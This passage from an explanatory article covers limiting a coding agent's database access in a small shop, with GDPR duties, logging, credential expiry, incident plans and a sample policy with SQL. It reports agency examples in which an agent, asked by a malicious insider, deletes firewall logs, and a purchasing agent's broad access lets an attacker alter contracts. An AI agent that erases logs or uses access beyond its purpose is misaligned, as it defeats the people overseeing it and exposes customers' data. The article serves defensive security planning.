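The shop needs to know how long its provider keeps prompts. If the provider keeps them for 30 days, customer 7's address can remain there for 30 days after the shop has deleted it. The shop also needs to know whether the provider trains models on the shop's data, because removing one customer from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row. And it must know in which countries the provider stores and processes the data, because the GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data outside the European Economic Area. The GDPR also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on the shop's behalf.

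These answers can differ between a personal subscription and a business account with the same provider. A developer who signs in with a personal account may send customers' data to a company that has no suitable contract with the shop. Changing the model in a menu can have the same effect. An agent that divides its work between models, as Pinto's did, may be subject to more than one provider's terms.

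### Logs that name the agent and the person

After an incident, the shop needs to know which agent ran a query and who was using that agent. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary queries by default. With query logging on, it can record the role and a label called the application name, but the agent can change the label. A separate role for each combination of agent and person is more reliable.

The log contains the text of each query but not the rows it returned. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend also recording what information an agent retrieved. That would make a leak easier to investigate, but the log would then hold another copy of customers' data. A small shop could log only the queries and keep the agent's transcripts for a limited time under tighter access.

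The agent must not be able to edit the log. In one example from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent write access to a file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

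### Expiry dates and incident plans

Access that made sense at the start can become dangerous as other systems change. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments. If the access had had an expiry date, the company would have had to review whether the agent still needed all of it.

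The incident plan should begin with stopping the agent. The NCSC advises that a team always be able to "pull the plug", and Turner notes that this can mean cutting off network access as well as ending the agent's process. In the shop, somebody would also have to revoke the agent's role, close its open connections and save the logs before anything overwrites them. The team can then use the credential inventory to see which passwords to replace.

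Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A breach includes accidental loss or destruction of data as well as disclosure, so an agent that empties the customers table may cause a notifiable breach even if no outsider sees the data.

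To find out whether anyone had used a stolen password, a shop with a database on Railway would have had to check for unfamiliar connections. It could do that only if it had been logging connections before the attack.

### What official guidance asks for

The official advice on agents is recent, and little of it is final.

| Guidance or law | Date | Main demand on access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
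| NIST concept paper on agent identity | 5 February 2026 | apply existing identity standards to agents | draft |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | 1 May 2026 | no broad access, especially to sensitive data | advice |
| NCSC interim advice | 20 August 2026 | match controls to autonomy and risk | advice, until formal guidance replaces it |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition | a list of security risks to address | voluntary |
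| GDPR and UK GDPR | in force | legal basis, limited purpose, security, breach notification | binding |

The NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how identity standards can work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST still plans to publish practical guides.

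NIST, the NCSC and the joint guidance agree that each agent needs a separate identity, as few permissions as possible and credentials that expire quickly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has an entry on "excessive agency". According to Salomon and colleagues' summary, this risk arises when a model has too many functions or permissions, or is left to make too many decisions. The remedies include granting only the permissions the model needs and requiring confirmation of high-impact actions.

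The sources disagree most clearly about which tasks are suitable for agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that reads customer records, although more than two-thirds of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The NCSC co-wrote that guidance, but in its August advice it accepts that some agents will have production access and asks for stronger controls as their autonomy grows. The August advice is more useful to a team that has already decided to give an agent access, though it leaves more to the team's judgment.

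The joint guidance and NIST also differ on how much to rely on human approval. The joint guidance calls for a person to approve every high-impact action, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. A team can follow both by making high-impact actions rare.

None of this advice is legally binding on the shop, but the GDPR applies if the shop serves customers in the EU, and the UK version applies if it serves customers in the UK. National authorities enforce the EU law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK one. Neither law mentions agents, but under both, the company is responsible for personal data that an agent handles for it. Industry rules, such as the card industry's limits on test data, can add duties. The advice may still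 matter legally because both laws require appropriate security, and a company that ignored well-known recommendations would find it harder to argue that it had met that requirement.

### A one-page policy for the shop

For the refund repair, the whole policy fits on a page. Nora Field is the shop's developer and Sam Ortiz its manager.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | Sam Ortiz, on 7 December 2026 |
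| Purpose | Find orders that we refunded in full after a partial return, and draft corrections |
| Legal basis | Our legitimate interest in correct refunds and accounts; the agent needs no names or addresses |
| Owner | Nora Field; Sam Ortiz if Nora is away |
| Agent | Nora's coding agent, under the role refund_reader_nora |
| It may | Read the orders table in production; test corrections on invented orders |
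| It may not | Read customers or support_tickets, or change production. Nora checks and runs the corrections |
| Credentials | One password, valid until the expiry date. Nora searches the agent's account for others before it starts |
| Model provider | Company account only; no training on our data; prompts deleted within 30 days; processing in the EU |
| Logs | Every query, kept for 90 days where the agent can't edit them |
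| Expiry | 11 December 2026, 18:00 UTC. A script closes the agent's connections and removes the role |
| If something goes wrong | Anyone may stop the agent. Nora revokes its role, saves the logs and replaces exposed passwords. Sam decides the same day whether to notify the authority and customers, within the 72-hour limit |

The database can carry out several of these decisions:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_reader_nora LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
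  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-11 18:00+00';
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_reader_nora;
ALTER ROLE refund_reader_nora SET log_statement = 'all';
COMMENT ON ROLE refund_reader_nora
  IS 'Refund repair. Owner: Nora Field. Remove after 11 December 2026.';
```

The expiry date in the first statement only stops new password logins. Connections that are already open keep working, so the policy also needs the script. An administrator has to run the third statement, which turns on logging. An ordinary role can't switch that logging off, whereas the earlier read-only role can switch off its own time limits. The comment lets anyone who later finds the role see why it exists.

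Like other permissions, these settings don't control what the agent does with the orders it reads. If it worked out which customers spend the most, only someone who read the log and knew what the access was for would recognise the problem.

### Small teams and unread policies

A developer who runs the shop's software alone might reasonably object that this is a lot of paperwork for one bug. Filling in twelve lines could take longer than the agent needs to find the fault. A team that creates 40 branches a day can't write a policy for each one, and people may stop reading the policies. NIST acknowledges that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

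But most of the page doesn't have to be written each time. The shop can classify its tables once, treating any new column as sensitive until someone decides otherwise. It can also settle the provider's terms, the logging and the incident plan once for all its agents. A setup script then needs as input only who is using the agent, why, and which tables it needs. The script creates the role, sets the expiry date, turns on logging and writes the comment. If someone requests a sensitive table, the script waits for the manager's approval.

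The script can also check the restrictions by logging in as the agent and trying to read the customers table. If the query succeeds, the script removes the role. Salomon and colleagues call for similar evidence before a team treats a risky arrangement as fixed, because the access may remain even if there are no new alerts. This test keeps the agent within the table permissions even if nobody reads the policy again.

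The automation has drawbacks. An expiry date can interrupt a long job overnight, and a developer may respond by asking for a year next time. The shop can set a maximum lifetime of, say, a week and require approval for anything longer. A script will also accept "debugging" as a purpose, and only a person can judge whether the purpose justifies access to the data. That judgment takes a few minutes for the refund repair. It may take much longer for an agent that would read every support ticket, but the delay is justified because the shop can't take the tickets back once the agent has read them.
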